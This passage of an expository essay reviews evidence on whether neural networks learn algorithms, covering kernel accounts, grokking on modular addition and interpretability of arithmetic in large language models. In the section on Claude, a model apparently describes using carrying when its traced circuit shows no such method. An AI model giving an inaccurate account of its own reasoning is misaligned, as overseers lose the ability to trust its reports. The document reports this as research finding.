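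A lazy network can generalise without learning any new features, so good test accuracy alone is not evidence for the middle claim. The question is how many useful networks are lazy. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes one that is not, a network trained to predict the angle of a face in a photograph. Two photographs of faces at the same angle may differ greatly pixel by pixel, but the network's deeper layers represent them similarly. It can therefore accurately predict a rotation of 60 degrees after seeing only distant angles, whereas a kernel based on pixel distance would need examples close to 60 degrees. Wilson thinks neural networks are distinctive mostly because they learn representations, although he adds that researchers have also built kernel methods that learn their similarity formula.

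In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) tried to extend the kernel account to all networks, lazy or not. The equation for the rate of change holds for any network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. Domingos adds up the tangent kernel along the path the weights take in training and calls the total the path kernel. In the limit of very small steps, the trained network's output equals the untrained network's output plus a sum of path-kernel comparisons with the training examples. He concludes that a deep network in effect memorises its training data and matches new inputs against it, and he doubts that deep learning discovers new representations.

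The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The path kernel depends on the weights throughout training, so the similarity scores already reflect whatever features the network learned, and nobody can write the kernel down until training has finished. Domingos also notes that his coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input x, whereas an ordinary kernel method has the same coefficients for every input. This greatly weakens the argument, because if the coefficients may vary freely with x, almost any function can take this form, even with a single training example.

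The theorem would also hold for a network that had learned the school method of addition perfectly. For that network, two sums might count as similar because they require the same carries, even if their digits are very different. Domingos points out that inputs far apart in the ordinary sense can be close under a path kernel, as the peaks of a sine wave are. But he also uses his theorem to explain why networks become unreliable far from their training examples, and that explanation is much weaker if "far" depends on what the network has learned. His theorem describes how training examples influence a prediction, but it gives no reason to think that the network's procedure is a lookup.

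### Lossy compressors

Language models are trained with log loss, which also appears in the theory of Solomonoff induction. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argued in January that language models fit distributions and do not search for the mechanisms behind them. In a later revision, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim develop the argument that this makes the models statistical compressors and not estimators of Solomonoff induction.

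The argument starts from an identity. If text comes from a distribution P and the model assigns probabilities Q, the model's expected log loss is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The entropy, H(P), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between the text's distribution P and the model's distribution Q, and is zero only when they are equal. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, the best Q is therefore P. If engineers filter or reweight the text, the best Q is the resulting distribution. The loss does not list programs or weight them by length.

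These premises are not equally well supported. The identity and its optimum are proved, and anyone can check that the loss has no term for program length. Zenil and his co-authors argue convincingly that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff-like prediction, because a compressor that only detects repeated strings also does well on most files. But they assume that extra computation goes only into fitting the same distribution more accurately with the same class of models, and they acknowledge that this is a simplified case, not a theorem about neural training. The word "lossy" can describe only what the weights retain of the training data, because a language model combined with a suitable coding scheme can store a file exactly.

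The argument's main weakness is that it assumes unlimited data. A real network trains on a finite sample that many solutions fit, and the identity does not determine which of them training will find. Furman's proposed preference for simple programs would affect which one it finds, through the architecture and gradient descent. Zenil and his co-authors accept that a network could learn a bounded version of Solomonoff's method. They deny only that the training objective guarantees this, and they are right.

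In one of their experiments, each method was given the first 16 bits produced by one of 48 hidden rules and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 54.4 per cent right, little better than guessing. A vote among all the candidate rules that fitted the first 16 bits got 74.8 per cent. However, the transformer had trained only on those 16 bits, while the vote started with a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one. The vote also gave every rule equal weight. Weighting the rules by program length, as Solomonoff would, reduced accuracy to 65.4 per cent, so the vote's advantage came from its list of rules and not from a preference for short programs.

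A second experiment compared 26 versions of existing language models, ranging from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The KT code is a simple predictor that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared so far. A weighted vote that gives the KT code a tenth of the total weight can never trail it by more than −log₂(0.1), or 3.32 bits, for the reason given earlier for Solomonoff's guarantee. On their worst sequences of 24 digits, all 26 models trailed the KT code by more than that, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 128 bits and a median of 36.5.

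The figure of 3.32 bits comes from giving the KT code a weight of one tenth, which is an arbitrary choice. Solomonoff induction can trail the KT code by about the length of the shortest program for that code, which is much more than three bits on any ordinary universal computer. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether it stops growing. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for three models but kept growing for three others. A vote that gave the KT code a smaller weight would also produce a gap that levelled off in that range.

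The growing gaps are evidence against the strong claim for those models, but the test was artificial. The researchers considered only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them, which discarded up to 83 per cent of one model's total probability. On a related measure, putting spaces between the digits removed much of an apparent effect of model size. The models also had no chance to reason in writing, which is where ARC scores improved most.

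### Ordinary statistics with soft preferences

Wilson's objection is milder and in some ways supports the program view. He argues that a learner can have enormous capacity and still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, meaning one that ranks solutions without ruling any out. None of this is specific to neural networks.

His simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. Training minimises its error on the data plus a penalty

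Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty rises steeply with the power, so the polynomial uses high powers only when low ones cannot fit the data. Given points on a straight line, it returns a straight line. Given pure noise, it fits the noise. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method closely related to kernel regression, reproduces the partly random labels experiment on CIFAR-10. It fits every wrong label and still generalises reasonably, so it is another learner that passes this test without searching for programs.

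Wilson goes further and offers a guarantee that covers all these learners. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the learned function, given the architecture. The size of the network does not appear. K is uncomputable, but the size of the trained network's compressed file provides an upper limit for it, apart from a small correction.

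With δ set to 0.05, a network that makes no errors on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a test error of at most about 26 per cent if its learned function can be described in 10,000 bits, and at most about 8 per cent if it can be described in 1,000. For the random labels, which take about 166,000 bits, the formula gives 107 per cent, so it rightly provides no guarantee. Wilson cites a guaranteed CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6 per cent for a real network with millions of weights.

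This partly answers Sterkenburg and colleagues. Researchers must still fix the description language before they see the data, but then a short description of the individual function is enough. To apply the bound, researchers can also compress a trained network and measure how small it gets, which the random-label experiment did not do.

But a short description need not be an algorithm in the sense that matters here, since a straight line has one, and so does a smooth curve with few bends. Wilson, who treats Solomonoff induction as the ideal, believes that both networks and real-world data favour low Kolmogorov complexity. This would explain why one architecture can succeed on so many problems despite the no free lunch theorems. He disagrees with Furman about how much this preference reveals. Simplicity can explain why a network generalises without establishing that it composes steps. Wilson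 also leaves open why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly, so his account shows that a soft preference is sufficient but not where it comes from.

### Where the predictions differ

Each of these views can be set against the program view on a question that experiments could decide:

- On Chollet's original view, a network that must answer immediately, without notes or search, should keep failing on unfamiliar rules however much ordinary training it gets. The program view predicts that larger networks will learn procedures they can reuse on such rules. GPT-4.5's score favours Chollet, and a high score on new puzzles from a network answering in a single pass would count heavily against him.
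- If a network is lazy, its features after training should be almost the same as before, and kernel regression with its starting tangent kernel should match its test accuracy. The program view predicts that training builds new circuits, and that damaging one will spoil every input that depends on that step.
- Domingos's theorem makes no prediction that conflicts with the program view, but his reading of it does. If networks match inputs against stored examples, accuracy should fall with distance from the training data in any measure fixed beforehand. A network that had learned to add would be as accurate on unfamiliar sums as on familiar ones, provided they needed the same steps.
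- Zenil and his co-authors propose comparing sequences that look equally regular to ordinary statistics but come from programs of different lengths. If networks are only statistical compressors, they should find these sequences equally hard. The strong claim predicts that they will do better on the ones with shorter programs.
- Wilson's bound gives the same guarantee to any two learners with equal training error and equally short descriptions, whether or not either has learned an algorithm. It covers only new data from the same source as the training data. The program view predicts a difference outside that range, where a polynomial fitted to small sums has no particular reason to handle parity or carrying, but a learned procedure might.

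## What small networks learn: the case of modular addition

The most thoroughly studied evidence for the weak claim comes from small networks that learned modular addition. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, called the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of about 100, there are only about 10,000 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on all of them and trace how it reaches its answers.

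### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic. Each table held the results of one operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. They trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. They gave each number an arbitrary symbol that didn't reveal its place in the order, so the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

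In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the division table. It had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps, then began to rise, and was close to perfect after almost a million. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

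Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. The delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy shrank with more data and grew quickly with less. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median wait for generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent.

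The network never generalised on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. This is evidence against the strong claim, because a very short program computes that formula and fits all the data. But Power and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so the network might have found that program with longer training.

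### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer on addition with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. Furman's essay credits this set-up to Power and colleagues, but they used a modulus of 97 and a two-layer transformer.

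The network first converts each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. An attention layer then combines information from the two inputs, weighting each by a share that depends on both. Next, 512 hidden units each compute a weighted sum of the result and replace it with zero if it is negative. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

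The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it places the number a at the angle 2πka/P. If k is 1, the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go once around the circle in order, and if k is 2, they go around twice. Writing w for 2πk/P, the embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention layer and hidden units combine the two inputs with the standard identities

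cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position of a + b on the circle. A whole turn leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. To compare this position with a possible answer c, the output layer uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

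The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The network adds up these cosines for a few frequencies, with a coefficient α for each:

score of c = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The calculation can be done by hand with a modulus of 7. If a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. At k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, past the one before. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78), which is about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table compares all seven answers, with both coefficients set to 1.

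| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency, but by 1.60 with two. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. At modulus 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out.

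This is a program in the sense used so far, since each step acts on only a few quantities. Its first step is a lookup table, but with 113 rows instead of 12,769. The school method of addition similarly relies on 200 memorised cases. Unlike the school method, this program cannot handle larger numbers. A 114th symbol would have no embedding, and a different modulus would need a different circle.

### Testing the explanation

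Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that their network worked this way. The embeddings could have contained waves at any of 56 frequencies, but only six were of noticeable size, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula above, with five coefficients, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the about 1.4 million scores that the network produces over all pairs.

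A close fit does not prove that the network depends on these waves, so the researchers deleted parts of the calculation, a method called ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They applied the same test to the output of the hidden units, where ten directions carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

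The individual hidden units are less fully explained. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change accuracy, but the other 79 units were left as they were.

Four more networks that started from different random weights learned the same method but used different sets of three or four frequencies. Every other network in the study that trained with weight decay and generalised correctly also learned this method. Some of these had trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs and generalised immediately, so a network can learn the algorithm without grokking.

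This evidence establishes the weak claim, because the networks depend on a circle and a trigonometric identity that nobody gave them. It supports the middle claim only for tasks of this kind. Because the symbols are arbitrary, a new pair has no obvious neighbours, so a network could not find the answer simply by interpolating between similar inputs. Photographs and text offer many more ways to be nearly right, so success on them is weaker evidence of an algorithm.

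### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the trained network used, they went back and measured two losses at each stage of training. The first was the network's loss when only those frequencies were left in its scores, and the second was its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies were removed.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely changed, but the trigonometric circuit was forming. Removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged the network's answers on the training pairs, and the sum of its squared weights fell. Between 9,400 and 14,000, that sum fell sharply as the memorised solution disappeared, and test loss suddenly dropped. Test accuracy therefore jumped after the algorithm had formed,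 while the network was losing what it had memorised.

Researchers can see the gradual progress only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, calls grokking the most complete demonstration of such progress measures, but notes that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen.

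### Why the network abandons memorisation

During the long plateau, the network already answers every training pair correctly, so it is not obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. Training then minimises

total loss = training loss + (α/2) Σ wⱼ²

where α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The training loss never quite reaches zero, because raising the scores of the right answers makes the network more confident and reduces the loss a little further. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which increase the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

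Suppose two circuits give the right answers equally high scores, but the squared weights add up to 200 in the memorising circuit and 100 in the generalising one. They have the same training loss, but the generalising circuit has half the weight penalty. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that computes the sum can handle new examples without changing. The generalising circuit therefore becomes more efficient than the memorising one above some critical size of training set. For grokking to occur, it must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

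Varma and colleagues checked these conditions in a simple simulation with two competing components. The simulation reproduced the late drop in test loss when one component generalised, was more efficient and grew more slowly than the other. But both components were fixed lookup tables, one of which contained the right answers to the test. A grokking curve alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, and such evidence has to come from the weights.

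The theory also led to predictions that the researchers then confirmed on real networks:

- If a network that has grokked continues training on a small enough part of its data, it should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero once the smaller training set was below a certain size. That size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory requires.
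- Near the critical size, the two circuits might share control and produce middling accuracy. The theory allowed this "semi-grokking" but did not require it. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

Ungrokking is especially strong evidence because the smaller data set contained nothing that contradicted the algorithm. The network had a procedure that answered every question correctly, but lost it because a table of answers could now fit the data with smaller weights. The preference for algorithms therefore depends on how much data there is to fit. A preference for short programs would give a similar result, since a table with only a few entries is shorter than any procedure, so the experiment does not show whether training favours short programs or only small weights.

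The account is incomplete, because the famous run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking in their own networks without some form of regularisation, a technique that discourages overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They did not test this idea, which would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay but takes longer.

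Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasise the overall size of the weights. In their account, training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size falls in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data quickly, but its weights take much longer to shrink into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Because the delay depends heavily on the training setup, it would be a mistake to treat its end as the moment the network discovers a program.

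### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it always combined the two inputs in the same proportions. The standard network used the trigonometric method, which they call the Clock. That method has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which ordinary attention is well suited to do.

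The network with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a method that they call the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor points in the direction of half the angle for a + b. To recover the full angle, the network relies on absolute values, which are easy for hidden units because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The quantity |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so subtracting one absolute value from another approximately doubles the angle. The score of answer c is then about

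|cos(πk(a − b)/P)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor lowers the right answer's score for some pairs more than others, even when they have the same sum. In the earlier example, with a modulus of 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 give 2. At k = 1 the Pizza gives the right answer a score of 1 for the first pair but only about 0.22 for the second. A second frequency helps, because at k = 2 the score for 3 + 6 is about 0.90. The same problem occurs on an ordinary clock face, where the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

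When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while the standard network reached 100 per cent. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock.

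The researchers varied how much of the attention layer's normal behaviour they allowed, and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as they allowed more. Wider networks switched only at higher levels of attention. The choice of algorithm therefore depended on which operations the architecture made easy, as well as on the task.

Both methods support the weak claim. The middle claim is harder to support, because only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict test. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks' methods for future study. These networks may have learned algorithms too, but even on such a simple task, good test accuracy did not show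 which algorithm a network had learned, or whether it had learned one at all.

### A dispute over permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network can learn a 120 by 120 table of their combinations. This table and modular addition both define what mathematicians call a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For each possible answer c, it multiplies this matrix by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is largest when c is the right answer. For modular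 addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), so the trigonometric method is a special case.

In a network that had learned the permutations of five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and using only those two reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general method in different groups and architectures, but the representations a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied from run to run.

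Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the hidden units sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to a given place. A typical unit adds a number determined by the first permutation's coset to a number determined by the second's. The total is zero exactly when the combined permutation has a particular property, such as sending 1 to 5. The unit responds only to positive totals, so other units with the signs reversed respond to the negative ones. Twenty-five such properties are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

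These descriptions may be closer than the dispute suggests. The 25 facts form a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones. This grid is a matrix representation that contains one of the two representations Chughtai and colleagues found. The other representation records whether a permutation is even or odd, and Stander and colleagues found units for this in every network they trained. The scores would therefore look much the same on either account, and the disagreement is over whether the hidden units multiply matrices or check class membership.

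The weak claim holds under either description, since nobody supplied either procedure. But the dispute raises the standard of proof for identifying an algorithm. Both teams had complete access to small networks, knew the relevant mathematics and tested their explanations, and they still disagreed about the steps. Stander and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to be confident about such explanations, even in a setting this simple.

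### One description for many solutions

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the differences between the solutions networks learn for modular addition are superficial. They propose that transformers and simpler layered networks all use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

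A prime modulus such as 113 does not split into smaller factors in this way, but the network's waves can roughly substitute for them. The wave with k = 14 nearly repeats every 8 numbers, so it gives roughly the remainder on division by 8. Waves that nearly repeat at other intervals narrow down the answer. McCracken and colleagues report that individual units respond only to these approximate remainder classes. They also predict from theory that networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer need a number of features that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments confirmed this.

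If they are right, modular addition supports the middle claim better than the work on clocks and pizzas suggested, because the networks that looked different would share one method. But the description of that shared method is more abstract and omits details that affect behaviour. The Clock and the Pizza may both combine approximate remainders, yet only the Pizza becomes unreliable when its inputs are on opposite sides of a circle. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description has to include.

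### Grokking without neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same late generalisation in Gaussian processes and even in linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum of its inputs. They also caused grokking on arithmetic data by adding inputs that contained irrelevant information. They suggest grokking may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

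*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) extends the finding to modular arithmetic, using kernel methods with the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which directions in the input most affect a model's predictions. A kernel method can use this matrix to update its measure of similarity, whereas a lazy network's kernel stays fixed.

The weak claim does not depend on grokking, so these results don't affect it. But they weaken a common argument for the middle claim, which is that a sudden rise in test accuracy marks the point at which a network stops storing answers and learns a program. Linear regression can produce the same rise without composing any steps. The kernel result also shows that modular arithmetic can be learned from examples without a neural network or its usual training method. Like the networks of Nanda and colleagues, though, the kernel method learns features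 suited to the task.

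## What has been found inside large models

Researchers have traced some computations in large models, first in an image classifier and later in language models. This is harder than tracing a network trained only on modular addition, because a large model does thousands of tasks with the same weights and nobody can test more than a tiny sample of its inputs.

### Wheels, windows and dog heads

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They collected the images that most strongly activated each neuron, or hidden unit. Neurons in the first layers responded to edges and patches of texture, and those in later layers responded to curves, then to eyes, wheels and windows. The researchers then examined the weights connecting neurons in one layer to those in the next.

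The car detector has strong connections from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. In a convolutional network, each connection has a separate weight for each nearby position in the image. Windows raise the car detector's output if they are near the top and lower it if they are near the bottom, while wheels have the opposite effect. The neuron therefore detects windows above wheels. For dog heads, the network has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to either.

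These circuits build complex detectors from simpler ones and reuse the same parts for many labels, as a program would. They are evidence for the weak claim in a network of realistic size, but much weaker evidence for the middle claim, because reading the weights between chosen neurons doesn't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on these circuits. For instance, the classifier could recognise many cars from the road beneath them.

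### How an induction head copies

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers contain many heads, each of which can copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a kind of head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Zorvik Lamm", a name the model has never seen, and the word "Zorvik" has just appeared again. If each word is one token, the model works as follows:

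1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lamm" now holds a record that the previous token was "Zorvik".
2. At the second "Zorvik", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds the position of "Lamm".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position and raises its score, so the model predicts "Lamm".

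The induction head mechanism works on random strings of tokens as well as on names, so a table of common word pairs could not replace it. It takes two steps in a fixed order, and Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers did not develop it.

In larger models, induction heads formed during a short period of training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For larger models, the evidence that the heads cause it is mostly that the two changes happened at the same time. Induction heads are among the clearest algorithms found in language models, but they only explain predictions that a model can make by copying.

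### Arithmetic by heuristics

Arithmetic is a harder test because copying doesn't help. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used a method called activation patching, in which they ran a model on one problem, replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how the answer changed.

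In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator in an arithmetic problem to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced with average values, the circuit preserved 96 per cent of the full model's performance on problems the full model had answered correctly, measured by the right answer's score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of this performance.

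Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The researchers listed such patterns and counted a neuron as a heuristic if its activity overlapped enough with one of them. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation were heuristics.

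Deleting all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Each problem depends on several heuristics, so the others can partly make up for the loss of one. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" that jointly favour the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

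They also looked for a change of method during training, like the one in grokking, but found none in Pythia-6.9B. The heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000, and they developed gradually until training ended at step 143,000.

### Arithmetic by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They tested addition of whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They concluded that all three models use a form of the trigonometric method that small networks learn for modular addition.

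In their account, the model represents a number a by its position on a straight line and on four circles. For each circle it stores

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

so the position repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the researchers use the same word for the combination with all four. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer.

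For 37 + 48, the circle with T = 10 must give 5 for 7 + 8, while the circle with T = 100 must give 85. Neighbouring numbers on the T = 100 circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the T = 10 circle they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much more reliable. The T = 100 circle is then needed only to distinguish 85 from 75 and 95, and the straight line can be used to distinguish 85 from 185.

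To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and then restored the model's internal representation of the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the original answer's score by 8.34. Restoring only the nine quantities of the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. Using a polynomial with nine terms instead raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not affect the answer, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success.

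The researchers could not find the operation that turns two helices into one, which is the most important step in the account, although they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. They call the method the Clock, but this is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so the evidence does not fully support the name. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other models', and the researchers acknowledge that a model may use several methods at once.

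### Two pathways in Claude

Anthropic described a third version in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. The substitute's units, called features, are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers then traced how strongly each feature influenced others on a particular prompt.

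Researchers found two parallel pathways in a large language model computing 36 + 59. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. The researchers found no sign of that method in the circuit, so a model's own account is poor evidence of which algorithm it runs.

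The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried across all subjects. The method also relies on features, which have a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different feature maps of the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no connection to God.

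### Whether the accounts conflict

The three percentages cannot be compared. The 96 per cent is the share of a score that a circuit preserves, the 86 per cent is the effect of a formula for one of the inputs, and the quarter is a share of prompts. But all three accounts describe mechanisms with parts that track a number's approximate size and parts that track its remainder, such as its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a neuron that reads the circle with T = 10.

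The bag-of-heuristics and trigonometric accounts differ on how the parts are organised. In a bag of heuristics, the rules have no order, and each one independently makes certain answers slightly more likely. In the trigonometric account, one group of neurons must build a representation of the sum for later groups to read. In a 32-layer model, Nikankin and colleagues could read the right answer at the last position only from layer 16 onwards. This result fits either account, because it shows when the answer appears but not whether later neurons use it.

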